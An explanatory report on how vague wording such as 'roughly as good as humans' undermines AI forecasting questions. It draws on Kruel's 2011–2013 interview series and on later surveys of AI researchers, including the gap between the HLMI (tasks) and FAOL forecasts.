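# Operational definitions in AI forecasting questions: replacing "roughly as good as humans" and "provably friendly"

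## What makes a forecasting question answerable

People who want to know where artificial intelligence (AI) is heading often ask a group of researchers or forecasters how likely some event is by a given year, or in which year it will happen. Governments and companies use the answers to plan. The answers are useful only if the question is worded so that everyone answering understands it the same way and somebody can later check the answers against what happened.

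Between 2011 and 2013 Alexander Kruel, a contributor to the community blog LessWrong, emailed such questions to AI researchers and other academics. *XiXiDu's AI Risk Interview Series* (Gyrodiot, 2020) collects the latest version. Kruel asked by what year AI would be "roughly as good as humans" at programming, engineering, mathematics and science, allowing for a machine that was better than humans or had uneven skills. He also asked how much it mattered to make AI "provably friendly" before building it. In the later wording, he asked how likely human extinction was if people built self-modifying AI that was "not provably non-dangerous".

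Nobody can score forecasts of when AI will be "roughly as good as humans" or "provably friendly" without more precise definitions. Suppose a respondent predicts that AI will become "roughly as good as humans" in 2030. If a machine that year programs better than most programmers but cannot run a chemistry experiment, observers could disagree about whether the forecast was right, and the question's wording would not settle it. "Provably friendly" is a bigger problem because a proof requires an exact statement, and "friendly" has no exact definition.

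A forecast can be scored only if its question has a yes-or-no answer. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) describes a competition sponsored by the US intelligence community that used the Brier score as its official measure. This score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives 70% to an event scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if it happens and 0.49 if it does not. Without an agreed outcome, the score cannot be calculated, and forecasters who appear to have been wrong fall back on two defenses that the paper lists, that the event almost happened or that it will happen eventually.

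### The parts of an operational definition

An operational definition specifies which observations would count as the event having happened. For a question about what AI can do, the definition has seven parts.

| Part | What the question writer has to settle | What "roughly as good as humans" leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| System | Which machine or machines count | Whether one system must do everything or several may share the work |
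| Tasks | What the system has to do | Whether science includes laboratory work |
| Comparator | The human standard | A typical person, a paid professional, a top expert or every human |
| Threshold | How good is good enough | How near "roughly" is, and how weak the weakest skill may be |
| Conditions | Cost, time, human help, number of tries | Whether a result counts if it costs more than a salary |
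| Judge and evidence | Who decides, and from what | A benchmark score, a published discovery or somebody's opinion |
| Date | By when, and which moment counts | Whether the clock stops at a private demonstration or a public release |

Forecasting platforms write these decisions down as resolution criteria, the rules for judging the question later. A date rules out the excuse that the event is still coming, and a threshold the excuse that it nearly happened.

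Test conditions can greatly change a result. If a system solves a certain kind of problem on 30% of its tries, and each try is independent, it will solve the problem at least once in ten tries about 97% of the time (1 − 0.7¹⁰). Two testers could therefore accurately report 30% and 97% for the same system if one allowed a single try and the other allowed ten.

It can be just as hard to specify which system a question is about. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, asked researchers when 39 tasks would become feasible for AI. They counted a task as feasible if "one of the best resourced labs" could build a system for it in less than a year, whether or not any lab chose to, so a task can meet the definition even if the system is never built.

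### The clairvoyance test

Decision analysis, which uses probability to help people choose between courses of action, has a simple test for the wording of a question. *A Manual for Encoding Probability Distributions* (Stael von Holstein and Matheson, 1978) describes it for interviewers who turn experts' judgments into numbers. The interviewer considers whether a clairvoyant could answer with a single number without asking what the question meant.

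"The price of wheat in 1980" fails the clairvoyant test because the clairvoyant would have to ask how much wheat, of what kind, on which day, at which exchange, and whether the interviewer wanted the buying or the selling price. Stael von Holstein and Matheson improved the question by specifying the Chicago Commodity Exchange, a quantity of 10,000 bushels, and the price when trading closed on June 30, 1980. Their version still omits the kind of wheat, which the exchange's rules presumably settled. Good questions often rely on an institution that has already defined the terms, but no institution grades intelligence the way an exchange grades wheat.

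Decision analysts usually picture the clairvoyant as someone who can look up every future newspaper and instrument reading but has no judgment. Such a person could list every theorem, program and experiment that AI will produce this century and would still have to ask Kruel which humans to compare it with and how close counts as "roughly as good". The feasibility wording of Grace and colleagues is fairly clear, but if no lab tries the task, no future newspaper will report whether it was feasible.

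"Roughly" is vague because it has no clear boundary, and "humans" is ambiguous as a standard of comparison because it has several distinct meanings. FutureSearch's *Write Resolution Criteria That Hold Up* gives an example of ambiguity in the question of whether Waymo, the driverless taxi company, will "expand to London". A press release, a testing permit and a paying passenger could each count as expansion, and they come months apart.

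A single phrase can have both faults. OpenAI's definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI), one of several competing definitions, is the ability to do "most economically valuable work". In the RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) point out that this leaves open what "most" means and which tasks qualify. A question writer can replace "most" with a somewhat arbitrary threshold, such as 80%, but must separately choose which tasks count, for example all work or only work at a computer.

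### One word, two events

People often fail to notice that they are using a word differently from others. SmartOrg's textbook *Decision Analysis for the Professional* (2021) describes an informal exercise in which senior executives wrote down the range of probability they meant by words such as "likely". In any group of moderate size, some of the ranges did not overlap. One person might mean 20 to 30% by "unlikely" and another less than 5%, and they believed they were communicating until they compared numbers. The same thing can happen with the name of an event, where the damage is easy to calculate.

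Suppose 100 researchers estimate the chance of AI being "as good as humans" by 2035. Fifty take this to mean that AI can do a typical professional's job unaided, and they answer 60%. The other fifty take it to mean that AI outperforms the best specialist in every field, including in manual skills, and they answer 10%. The average is 0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 10% = 35%.

The pooled 35% is not a forecast of either event. If the right probabilities are 60% for the easier event and 10% for the harder one, forecasting 35% instead adds (0.60 − 0.35)² = 0.0625 to the expected Brier score for the easier event and (0.10 − 0.35)² = 0.0625 for the harder one, so the pooled figure is a worse forecast whichever event the judge picks.

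The spread of answers can also mislead. The hundred researchers might all give the easier event 60% and the harder one 10%, but their raw answers would look like a split between optimists and skeptics because they read the question differently. Trends can mislead for the same reason. If next year's sample happens to contain seventy people with the easier reading and thirty with the harder one, the average will rise to 45%, and researchers will seem to have grown more confident even though nobody has changed their mind.

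### The test and the thing it stands for

Splitting the question in two prevents the pooling, but the asker may not have cared about either new question. The target concept is what the asker wants to know about, such as general intelligence or safety. The proxy gap is the difference between passing the stated test and having the property the test stands for.

The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who ran the winning team in the intelligence community's tournament, treats this as a trade-off between rigor and relevance. In *Edge Master Class 2015*, Tetlock (2015) observed that policymakers want to know about a foreign leader's intentions or the stability of the eurozone, while questions that pass the clairvoyance test tend to be about small things like Spanish bond yields. Tetlock proposes asking a cluster of small questions that each bear a little on the large one. For whether China is becoming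 more aggressive, these could cover topics such as a clash with Japan in the East China Sea, fishing rights, and defense spending. Margaret Levi, who was in the audience, objected that the separate events might not add up to aggression. Tetlock conceded this and claimed only that the answers should shift the odds one way or the other.

Even when a question is worded precisely, respondents sometimes answer the broader question behind it. One tournament question was whether French or Swiss medical teams would find polonium in the remains of the Palestinian leader Yasser Arafat. According to Tetlock, some forecasters with strong political views read this as asking whether Israel had killed Arafat, and answered no. The best forecasters saw that polonium could have got there in several ways and put the chance higher. The investigators did find evidence of it.

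Sarma and colleagues argue that operational definitions of AGI lead to earlier forecast dates, because forecasting platforms must narrow the concept to something a judge can verify, and a narrower target is easier to meet. This is plausible when the test covers only part of what people mean by AGI, but it fails when the test requires more. For example, a definition that includes a household chore cannot be met until robots can do that chore, even if the person asking cared only about reasoning.

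The physicist Percy Bridgman held that a concept cannot differ from the test used to measure it. "The concept is synonymous with the corresponding set of operations," he wrote in 1927, in a sentence that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009) quotes to introduce the doctrine. If length is defined as what a measuring rod yields, nobody can ask whether the rod measures length correctly. The standard objection is that a concept is more than any one test of it. A surveyor measures a field with a tape, and an astronomer measures the distance to the Moon by timing a pulse of light. Bridgman's formula implies that they are measuring two different things, and that it makes no sense to call one method more accurate. The psychologist B. F. Skinner writes in his collected papers, *Cumulative Record* (B. F. Skinner Foundation), that the formula "cannot be taken literally",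 and PhilPapers, an index of philosophical work, describes operationalism as "now widely rejected". Forecasters can still specify a test for a concept without accepting Bridgman's theory of meaning, but they then have to keep asking how far the test differs from what it is meant to measure.

### Existing, deployed, transforming

Two people can also agree on what AGI is and still be forecasting different events. Sarma and colleagues separate three stages: existence, deployment and transformation. A capability exists once some system has it, probably inside the company that built it. It is deployed when people have worked it into widely used products or workflows. Transformation begins when the capability measurably affects productivity, labor markets, national security or geopolitics. Computer scientists mostly forecast existence and economists mostly forecast transformation, so a researcher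 who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labor until 2045 may both be right. Productivity gains in US manufacturing trailed the first adoption of electricity by two to four decades, but Sarma and colleagues warn against expecting the same lag from software, given that ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months.

It is easy to confuse when a technology becomes feasible with when it is adopted. Grace and colleagues told respondents to "think feasibility, not adoption", including in their question on full automation of labor (FAOL), the point at which people could build machines to do any occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. They think some respondents may have given dates for adoption anyway. Sarma and colleagues make the same mistake in their own summary, which describes FAOL as requiring economic deployment.

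Sarma and colleagues conclude that differing definitions explain some but not all of the disagreement over AGI dates. People with similar training, who work in the same organizations and look at the same data, still reach very different conclusions. Sarma and colleagues base this judgment on a review of other people's work and don't quantify the share that definitions explain. But one result in the review is hard to attribute to definitions. The Millennium Prize Problems are a fixed, published list of mathematical questions, yet in a 2025 survey a quarter of the experts put the chance of AI solving one by 2040 at 81%, and another quarter put it at only 30%. Experts may disagree about how much human help "solving" allows, but that probably doesn't account for the whole 51-point gap.

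### Asking for three dates

Kruel asked respondents for the years by which they thought the event had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of happening, and the format has been common in AI surveys since. Someone who answers 2030, 2040 and 2070 is claiming a 10% chance by 2030, 40% between 2030 and 2040, 40% between 2040 and 2070, and 10% for later or never. The middle date is the respondent's median, and the distance between the outer dates shows how unsure the respondent is. Someone who puts the chance of "never" above 10% cannot give a third date.

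A survey can also get the same information by fixing the years and asking for the probabilities. Stael von Holstein and Matheson already distinguished the two methods. Using their favorite device, a wheel with two colored sectors that the expert compares with the event, they found it generally more effective to fix the value and ask for the probability, because the expert then weighs one event at a time. AI surveys call these fixed-probabilities and fixed-years framing.

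Whether a question fixes the probabilities or the years makes a large difference to the answers, though logically it should make none, since both versions pick out points on one curve. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), a survey of AI researchers, found framing effects in every question about dates. Grace and colleagues found the same with high-level machine intelligence, or HLMI (tasks), which they define as unaided machines doing every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents given fixed probabilities reached 50% at 17 years, and those given fixed years reached it at 34. Both groups saw the same definition, so the rest of the wording can affect a forecast even when the definition is careful. Nobody knows which framing is more accurate, and Grace and colleagues give them equal weight. They fit a gamma distribution to each person's three points and average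 the resulting curves. A gamma distribution always rises to 100% eventually, so it cannot represent a belief that HLMI might never arrive.

Kruel made the dates conditional on beneficial political and economic development and no global catastrophe. Stating such assumptions is useful, since Stael von Holstein and Matheson warn that experts silently leave wars and strikes out of their estimates because they do not feel responsible for predicting them. But the assumptions also need defining, because "beneficial" is as vague as "roughly".

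Three dates also cannot show what a respondent is unsure about. Someone unsure whether "humans" means typical people or top experts may give an early 10% year to allow for the lower standard and a late 90% year to allow for the higher one. The wide range looks like uncertainty about AI, but part of it comes from uncertainty about what the question means.

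## "When will AI be as good as humans?" The 2011–2013 interviews

Kruel wrote to people known for their work in AI or a neighboring field, and to others suggested by LessWrong readers. *Interview series on risks from AI*, a wiki page that indexes the replies, lists 36 people in 16 interviews. Most worked in AI or computer science, but the list also includes the mathematician Timothy Gowers and the statistician Larry Wasserman. Kruel told them by email that the purpose was to "estimate the academic awareness and perception of risks from AI". Even a puzzled reply helps with that, because it shows how a researcher understands the question, but it leaves a gap in the data for anyone making a forecast.

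Kruel received many puzzled replies and revised the questions in response. In *Interview Series On Risks From AI*, Kruel, writing as XiXiDu, recalled asking LessWrong's readers twice to refine the questions and changing them both times, without agreeing with every suggestion.

### Four versions of the question

At first Kruel asked for the three dates for "roughly human-level machine intelligence". An explanatory remark put the question and its assumptions about the world into probability notation, but this did not make "human-level AI" any less vague. Another question, about how fast such a machine might improve itself, had the same problem, because Kruel specified that the machine had a "100 GB Internet connection" but not what it could do.

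The next draft used the phrase "machine intelligence with roughly human-level efficient cross-domain optimization competence". Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of LessWrong, had defined intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization", meaning steering events toward a goal in many different fields with limited resources. This wording excludes even the strongest chess program and no longer suggests that the machine must resemble a person. It touches on two parts of an operational definition, the tasks and the conditions, but doesn't specify which fields count or how limited the resources are. A researcher who had never read Yudkowsky would probably have found this version harder to answer than the original question.

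Kruel then named the fields, asking about AI "roughly as good as humans at science, mathematics, engineering and programming". This revision did more than any other to specify which tasks counted, because respondents no longer had to decide whether to include housework or driving.

The last change, to the threshold, came after the fourth round of interviews, when a reader objected that "roughly as good as humans" required a machine to match people in every field at once, without surpassing them in any. Real machines are much better in some fields than in others, so respondents could reasonably say that no such match would ever happen. The reader proposed adding "or better, perhaps unevenly", so that the machine only had to be at least roughly as good as humans in each of the four fields. A machine with superhuman mathematics could meet this requirement, but would fail the old one if it was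 read as requiring a match. Kruel agreed, and the edit history in XiXiDu shows the phrase added in parentheses to three of the six questions.

The human standard used for comparison never became consistent. In the final list, the question about self-improvement starts from "roughly professional human-level competence", but the question about dates still uses only "humans". A respondent could reasonably conclude that Kruel intended two different standards, or that the difference was accidental.

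### Replies to "human-level"

Pat Hayes, a veteran AI researcher, refused to give a date for "human-level machine intelligence". Hayes argued that machines are superhuman in some ways and subhuman in others, so nobody can measure them on a single scale. If Kruel meant an accurate copy of a human being, Hayes answered "never", because people have no need for one. Brandon Rohrer, a researcher at Sandia National Laboratories, was asked the same questions and praised some of them for being specific. Rohrer gave three dates but called the answers guesses.

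Other respondents replaced the question with one they could answer. Nils Nilsson, one of the founders of AI research, had earlier proposed an "employment test" that counts how many human jobs machines can do. He told Kruel when he expected AI to do around 80% of jobs as well as people or better. This version specifies a list of tasks and a threshold. Several LessWrong readers admired it, but one of them soon pointed out that it leaves unclear how to count jobs. Holding a door open might be a job, and if every job counts equally, so might flossing horses' teeth, even if only one person in the world is paid to do it. Suppose there are 100 kinds of job, and 80 of them together employ a tenth of all workers. A machine that can do those 80 passes Nilsson's test if each kind of job counts once, but scores only 10% if jobs are weighted by their number of workers. The same reader noticed that weighting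 by workers is also a problem, because the weights shift as machines take over jobs.

Leo Pape, who worked on robotics and machine learning, assumed that human-level intelligence needed a body and expected it to take at least several hundred years. Donald Loveland, who worked on automated theorem proving, said it was unclear what Kruel meant and gave estimates for two events. He thought a machine might pass the simplest form of the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell it from a person by conversation, in about 20 years, but that "full functional replacements for humans" would probably take more than 100. Loveland was presumably equally optimistic in both answers, so the gap of 80 years or more comes from the choice of event.

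Abram Demski, then a doctoral student in computer science, found another ambiguity in "human-level", which could mean having an adult's abilities or a child's. Demski gave a 90% chance that a machine with an adult's abilities would become massively superhuman within five years, provided it could get more computing power. For a machine with a child's abilities, Demski added 20 years for the training it might need to reach adulthood.

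People still quote one forecast from the series, by Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind. TIME reports that Legg told LessWrong in 2011 that there was a 50% chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2028. The same article describes AGI as AI that can do "practically any cognitive task a human can do". Kruel's wording did not limit the question to cognitive tasks, and Pape, for one, did not read it as limited to them. AGI in TIME's sense may therefore not be the event Legg was forecasting, though readers will naturally assume it is.

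Legg made a more checkable prediction in a separate post on December 31, 2011. He predicted that within eight years there would be an impressive "proto-AGI", a single system with basic vision, sound processing, movement control and language, nearly all of it learned instead of programmed. The system would also solve a range of simple problems, including new ones. When the eight years were up, a LessWrong reader could use this list to ask how close researchers had come, which is harder to do with "human-level". The word "basic", which Legg applied to all four abilities, is still vague.

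### Replies after Kruel named the fields

The table lists the answers of everyone who gave all three dates in the four group rounds, where Kruel published several people's replies together. It also includes Demski's answers.

| Respondent | Wording received | 10% / 50% / 90% | What the respondent was dating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brandon Rohrer | Human-level | 2032 / 2052 / 2072 | Not stated |
| Tim Finin | Human-level | In 20 / 100 / 200 years | Not stated |
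| Nils Nilsson | Human-level | 2030 / 2050 / 2100 | AI able to do about 80% of jobs |
| Abram Demski | Human-level | 2017 / 2027 / 2062 | Not stated |
| Pei Wang | Four fields | 2020 / 2030 / 2050 | AI that works on the same principles as people |
| J. Storrs Hall | Four fields | 2020 / 2030 / 2040 | Not stated |
| Richard Loosemore | Four fields | 2015 / 2020 / 2025 | Not stated |
| Monica Anderson | Four fields | 2020 / 2026 / 2034 | AI that can turn a real situation into a formal problem |
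| Laurent Orseau | Four fields | 2017 / 2032 / 2100 | Human level in most domains, after years of training |
| Eray Ozkural | Four fields | 2025 / 2030 / 2045 | A program trained in all four fields |
| Kevin Korb | Four fields | 2050 / 2200 / 2500 | Not stated |

Pei Wang and J. Storrs Hall, who both worked on general AI, gave the same years for 10% and 50% and differed by ten years on the last. These similar dates do not show that they agreed about what machines will be able to do, because Wang's 2030 is a date for a kind of design. He explained that "roughly as good as humans" meant following roughly the same principles of information processing, and that such a machine need not have human capabilities, because its body, experience and motivation would differ. On this reading, a machine could qualify even if it were a poor scientist, and would not qualify if it worked on alien principles,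 however brilliant it was.

Paul Cohen, a professor at the University of Arizona, gave no date, although he knew which fields the question covered. AI programs had made modest scientific discoveries, and found or rediscovered bits of mathematics, as early as the 1970s, so by a low threshold the event had happened some forty years earlier. If Kruel meant complete, autonomous scientists, which few people were trying to build, Cohen saw "little reason to think that that's what we want" and expected another few decades of assistants that amplify human work.

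Monica Anderson, who ran a small AI research company, raised the issue of human help. If a person had chosen the equations and knew the values to put into them, software such as Mathematica could already do the rest in 2011. Anderson did not count this as AI, because the person had done the hard part. Her dates are for machines that can also set up the problem. Kruel's wording fits either reading, since it does not specify who does the setup.

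Several replies showed that the answer could shift by a decade or more depending on which milestone the question meant. Michael Dyer, a researcher on language understanding, declined to give percentages because the question did not distinguish between such an AI existing and being widely used, and decades passed between the first cell phone and billions of users. Eray Ozkural separated writing the right program from training it, which could take about ten more years. Laurent Orseau hoped that researchers would know by 2025 that they had built the core of a general AI, and allowed another 5 to 20 years for it to reach human level in most domains.

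Peter Gacs, who worked on the theory of computation, doubted that the question would ever be settled in the form Kruel asked it, because people build machines to complement human abilities, not to compete with them. Instead of a 90% date, he predicted that jokes about the stupidity of machines would take at least 80 more years to become outdated. That prediction can at least be judged, loosely, by whether people still tell such jokes.

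### Did the new wording work better?

One LessWrong reader thought that dropping "human-level" had improved the replies "a lot". The counts point the same way. In the four group rounds, three of the ten people who answered the human-level wording gave three dates, compared with seven of the eleven who answered the version with four fields. (Alan Bundy, a professor of AI, did not answer the questions directly and began by questioning the assumptions behind them.)

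This is weak evidence. Kruel did not assign the wordings at random, and said there was no well-defined method for choosing whom to ask. At least five of the seven who gave dates under the newer wording were working toward general AI, and people who choose that career are more likely to have a date in mind and to expect it soon. Six of the seven put the 50% date between 2020 and 2032, which may reflect their profession more than the question. People also chose whether to reply, and in the first round alone, eleven more experts either did not answer or did not want their answers published. One of them wrote that an honest answer would take "a little essay", because AI had already reached human level by some measures and was still far from it by others.

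The AI researcher William Uther answered two versions of the questions. Uther complained that the human-level questions were badly specified because they treated intelligence as a one-dimensional quantity, and pointed out that AI already beat the best people at chess, while no robot could clean up a child's messy bedroom. Asked how quickly a human-level machine might become superhuman, Uther replied that such a machine would presumably behave like a human, and that years of having an internet connection had not made Uther superhuman.

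Uther answered the second set of questions, the "cross-domain optimization" draft, more fully. Uther called "automated science" "a much clearer question" than human-level general intelligence, and gave as examples software that sorts data into classes and chips that run many biological experiments in parallel. Uther expected machines to take over simpler tasks while people kept deciding what to study, much as program managers do.

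But the question Uther found clearer asked whether machines would ever "overwhelmingly outperform humans at typical academic research", not when, and Uther gave no date in reply to either set of questions. Naming an activity gave Uther something to reason about, and the reasoning is informative, but it did not produce a forecast that anyone could score.

Anderson also gave dates of 2014, 2018 and 2022 for a machine that truly understood a human language as well as a 14-year-old. Her 50% year for language was eight years earlier than her 50% year for science, mathematics, engineering and programming. Dyer, by contrast, thought technical fields would be much easier for machines than language. A list of fields therefore makes the event seem easier to some experts and harder to others, depending on what they believe those fields require. John Tromp, a computer scientist who studies the game of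 Go, said that success in the four fields needed too much real-world understanding and social interaction to happen within 40 years, so specifying them hardly narrowed the question for him.

One of Kruel's draft questions asked how much human engineering and mathematics rely on other parts of cognition, such as social interaction and having a body. The answers would have helped to explain the dates interviewees gave, but Kruel cut the question when shortening the list.

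### Keeping the old phrase for comparison

Luke Muehlhauser of the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, suggested cutting it. In a comment on Kruel's draft, posted on LessWrong as lukeprog, Muehlhauser proposed a full rewrite of the questions. Most of the capability questions now referred to AI as skilled as humans at "technology design and general reasoning". But Muehlhauser put "human-level machine intelligence" back in the question about dates, and allowed "never" as an answer, so that the question would match a survey from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute.

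An imperfect question is worth repeating because two groups' answers can be compared only if both groups answered the same question. Rewording it, even to improve it, makes the earlier results harder to use. The comparison still fails if the groups interpret the wording differently, for example because one contains more people who, like Pape, think that intelligence needs a body.

Another reader noticed at once that it was unclear in Muehlhauser's version whether "human-level machine intelligence" was supposed to be equivalent to skill at "technology design and general reasoning". This matters to anyone who combines the replies. Suppose a respondent expects human-level machine intelligence in 2050, and expects a machine with human skill at technology design to become vastly superhuman in five years. Adding the two gives vastly superhuman machines in 2055. But if the respondent expects machines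 to match people at technology design in 2035, and to need another 15 years for housework and conversation, then the respondent's views imply vastly superhuman machines in 2040. The replies could not have revealed this difference, because the only question in Muehlhauser's version that asked for a calendar date used the vague phrase "human-level machine intelligence".

Asking for both dates would have provided both precision and comparability. Answers to the old question could have been compared with the earlier survey, answers to the new one would have dated a clearer event, and the gap between a respondent's two dates would have indicated how that person understood "human-level". But this would have added a question when Muehlhauser was trying to shorten the list so that more people would reply. Definitions also add length, which could discourage replies. When someone suggested giving the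 experts more background, another reader doubted that busy people would read it before answering a stranger's email.

Another reader wanted to begin by asking each expert what "human-level machine intelligence" meant to them. The reader admitted that this would make the dates hard to compare, as Nilsson's already were, but thought it more important to know what the experts meant.

Kruel took some of Muehlhauser's advice, shortening the list and keeping "general reasoning" in the question about self-improvement, with the four fields in brackets after it. But Kruel also used the four fields in the question about dates, so that question no longer matched the Oxford survey, and the later dates in Kruel's series were no longer comparable with the earlier ones.

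### What a list of fields leaves out

Kruel never said how to combine the four fields. Suppose a human scores 1 in each field, and a machine scores 4 in mathematics, 3 in programming, 1 in engineering and 0.5 in science. The machine's average is about 2.1, roughly twice the human level. "Better, perhaps unevenly" could mean that a machine must at least match humans in every field but may exceed them by different amounts, in which case this one fails because of its science score. It could also mean that strength in one field makes up for weakness in another, in which case it passes.

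The example also assumes that somebody has measured science on such a scale, and against a particular human. Even for the narrower skill of improving the machine's own source code, one reader asked which humans set the standard. The standard might be a group rather than an individual. Uther asked whether a laboratory with 50 researchers has "above human level intelligence". Hall pointed out that anyone with one human-level AI could make 20,000 copies and organize them like Google, so exceeding human ability would be a matter of money. On that view, the definition should include the number of copies.

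In a follow-up question, Kruel asked how much harder it would be to build AI "substantially better" than humans in the four fields. Four respondents, all given the same list of fields, applied very different thresholds. Cohen said that doing better than humans was not hard, since the earliest expert systems (programs that applied rules collected from specialists) had outperformed most people. Tromp guessed a decade or two, and Gacs, pressed for a number, said 30 years. Anderson took "better" to mean significantly better at predicting everyday events, and answered "never" because the world is too complex to predict.

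One reader suggested naming a test, such as scoring above 100 on an IQ test or passing the Turing test. An IQ score supplies a threshold, a comparator and a scoring method, which is nearly everything Kruel's wording lacked. Another reader replied that IQ tests mostly contain problems a computer would be expected to solve well once it understood the question, so a machine could score well without general intelligence. That reader thought "human-level" meant something closer to being as good at scientific research as a well-trained person of average intelligence. This definition is much closer to what Kruel wanted to know, and it names a comparator, but there is no standard test for it.

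## Professions, tasks and occupations in surveys of AI researchers

Someone surveying hundreds of people cannot write back to ask each one what they took "human-level" to mean, so the definition on the form matters more than it did in Kruel's interviews. Survey designers have tried definitions based on school exams, professions, tasks and occupations. Researchers gave the events these definitions describe a 50% chance of happening by years ranging from 2030 to 2164.

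The first polls used very broad phrases. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, describe several that preceded their own survey. In one, which the AI researcher Donald Michie reported in 1973, 67 British and American computer scientists estimated how many years it would take to reach "computing exhibiting intelligence at adult human level". In another, people at a 2006 conference at Dartmouth College voted on when machines would simulate learning and "every other aspect of human intelligence". Of the 123 who voted, 50 chose "more than 50 years" and 50 chose "never". The phrase, which echoes the 1955 proposal that began AI research, is so broad that someone who expected machines to do all human work but never to grieve could have voted "never".

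### Three tests and an undefined phrase

Seth Baum and colleagues replaced the broad phrase with three tests. At a 2009 conference on AGI, 21 participants estimated when AI would pass the Turing test, pass a third-grade exam (for nine-year-olds) and do Nobel-level research. According to Müller and Bostrom, the dates for a 50% chance were 2040 for the Turing test, 2030 for the exam and 2045 for the research.

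The human standard rises from a child to one of the best scientists in the world, yet only 15 years separate the earliest date from the latest. The respondents put the Turing test just five years before Nobel-level research, so they probably imagined a long and hostile interrogation. Loveland, in Kruel's series, expected a machine to pass the simplest form of the test about a decade sooner. Unless the question specifies the conversation's length and the judges, respondents must decide for themselves how hard the test is.

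At a conference in 2011, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom went back to an undefined phrase, asking when there would be a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of "human-level machine intelligence", assuming no global catastrophe halted progress. The median date that the 35 respondents gave for a 50% chance was 2050. This is probably the Oxford survey that Muehlhauser wanted Kruel's question to match.

Many of the same people had attended the 2009 conference, and Müller and Bostrom describe the 2011 group as a bit more guarded in its expectations. But the five-year difference could come entirely from the wording. Someone who expected Nobel-level research in 2045 might date "human-level" intelligence to 2050 because they thought it also required cooking and carpentry.

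### "Most human professions"

Müller and Bostrom invented the term "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) for their survey in 2012 and 2013. They thought "human-level intelligence" was elusive and provoked resistance, and that established terms such as "singularity" or "artificial general intelligence" would associate the questionnaire with a particular camp. They defined HLMI by behavior, as a machine able to do "most human professions at least as well as a typical human". AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, later used the same name for a much harder event, so this report calls Müller and Bostrom's version HLMI (professions).

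One expert wrote back that they could not say what a "typical human" was, though Müller and Bostrom persuaded the expert to answer anyway. The complaint was reasonable, because a typical human cannot perform surgery, and on one reading a machine could qualify as a surgeon by operating as badly as an untrained person. Müller and Bostrom presumably meant a typical surgeon, but they did not specify this on the form.

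Müller and Bostrom wrote that, in hindsight, they might have specified how many professions count as "most", and whether they meant most professions or "the professions most working people do". LessWrong readers had found the same problem in Nilsson's figure of 80% of jobs.

Müller and Bostrom invited four groups, and 170 of the 549 people replied.

| Group | Replies | Median 50% year |
|---|---|---|
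| People at two conferences on AGI | 72 of 111 | 2040 |
| People at a conference on the philosophy of AI | 43 of 88 | 2048 |
| The 100 most cited living AI authors | 29 of 100 | 2050 |
| Members of the Greek AI association | 26 of 250 | 2050 |
| All | 170 of 549 | 2040 |

The overall median of 2040 matches that of the AGI conferences because their participants sent 42% of the replies. If the four groups had been equal in size, the median would probably have been several years later. The mean was 2081, far later than the median, because the form accepted any year up to 5000 and a few very late answers pull a mean upward. Müller and Bostrom left out anyone who ticked "never", which was 7 people for the 50% date and 28 for the 90% date. Counting those answers as very late dates would push the 90% median beyond the published 2075.

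Another result suggests that some respondents misread the form. Before asking for dates, Müller and Bostrom asked which research approaches might contribute most to HLMI (professions), and about 18% ticked "No method will ever contribute to this aim". That answer implies that the machine will never exist, yet only two people, about 1%, ticked "never" for the year when it would have a 10% chance of existing. Unless most of the 18% left the dates blank, they contradicted themselves or understood one of the questions differently than Müller and Bostrom intended.

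### Every task and every occupation

AI Impacts has surveyed researchers on a much larger scale. Its latest round with published results appears to be from October 2023, when 2,778 people who had published at six leading AI venues took part, 15% of those contacted. In AI Impacts' October 2025 *FAQ*, Katja Grace mentions a 2024 round with results "coming soon".

Grace and her team tested the questions by having people take the survey while saying aloud what they thought each one meant. A LessWrong reader had suggested that Kruel do something similar. The tests let the team fix misunderstandings before thousands of people saw the survey. Even so, two questions produced answers that nobody has reconciled.

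One question asks about HLMI (tasks), the point at which "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The other asks about FAOL, the point at which people could build machines that meet the same standard in every occupation. Both questions tell respondents to ignore anything for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury.

HLMI (tasks) and FAOL should arrive at nearly the same time, because an occupation consists of tasks. A nurse takes blood and calms frightened patients, and deciding which to do first is another task. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can do everything a nurse does, and the only remaining obstacle would be some extra cost of combining the tasks. Machines that can do every occupation might not be able to do every task, because some tasks don't belong to any occupation.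 If anything, then, FAOL should come first, and its probability by any given year should be at least as high as that of HLMI (tasks).

The forecasts come out the other way round. Grace and colleagues found the same pattern in all three rounds.

| Survey | 50% chance of HLMI (tasks) | 50% chance of FAOL | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

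Chance is unlikely to explain the gap. In 2023, 1,714 people answered the question about tasks and 774 answered the one about occupations, and the survey software assigned the questions at random. The gap is smaller for the 10% dates, 2027 for tasks and 2037 for occupations, but in the same direction.

The choice of question also affects the trend. Between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, the forecast for HLMI (tasks) moved one year earlier, while the one for FAOL moved 28 years later. A newspaper could have reported either that researchers had barely changed their minds or that they had become far more skeptical about automation.

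### Why occupations might seem harder

Grace and colleagues write that they do not know what explains the gap, but they suggest several possibilities.

Only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption", so people answering the question about occupations may have allowed for wars or economic collapse. The forecast for HLMI (tasks) reaches 10% in 2027 and 50% in 2047, so it is probably near 30% in 2037. The forecast for FAOL that year is 10%. Disruption alone would account for this gap only if respondents saw a two-in-three chance of a disruption severe enough to prevent full automation by 2037.

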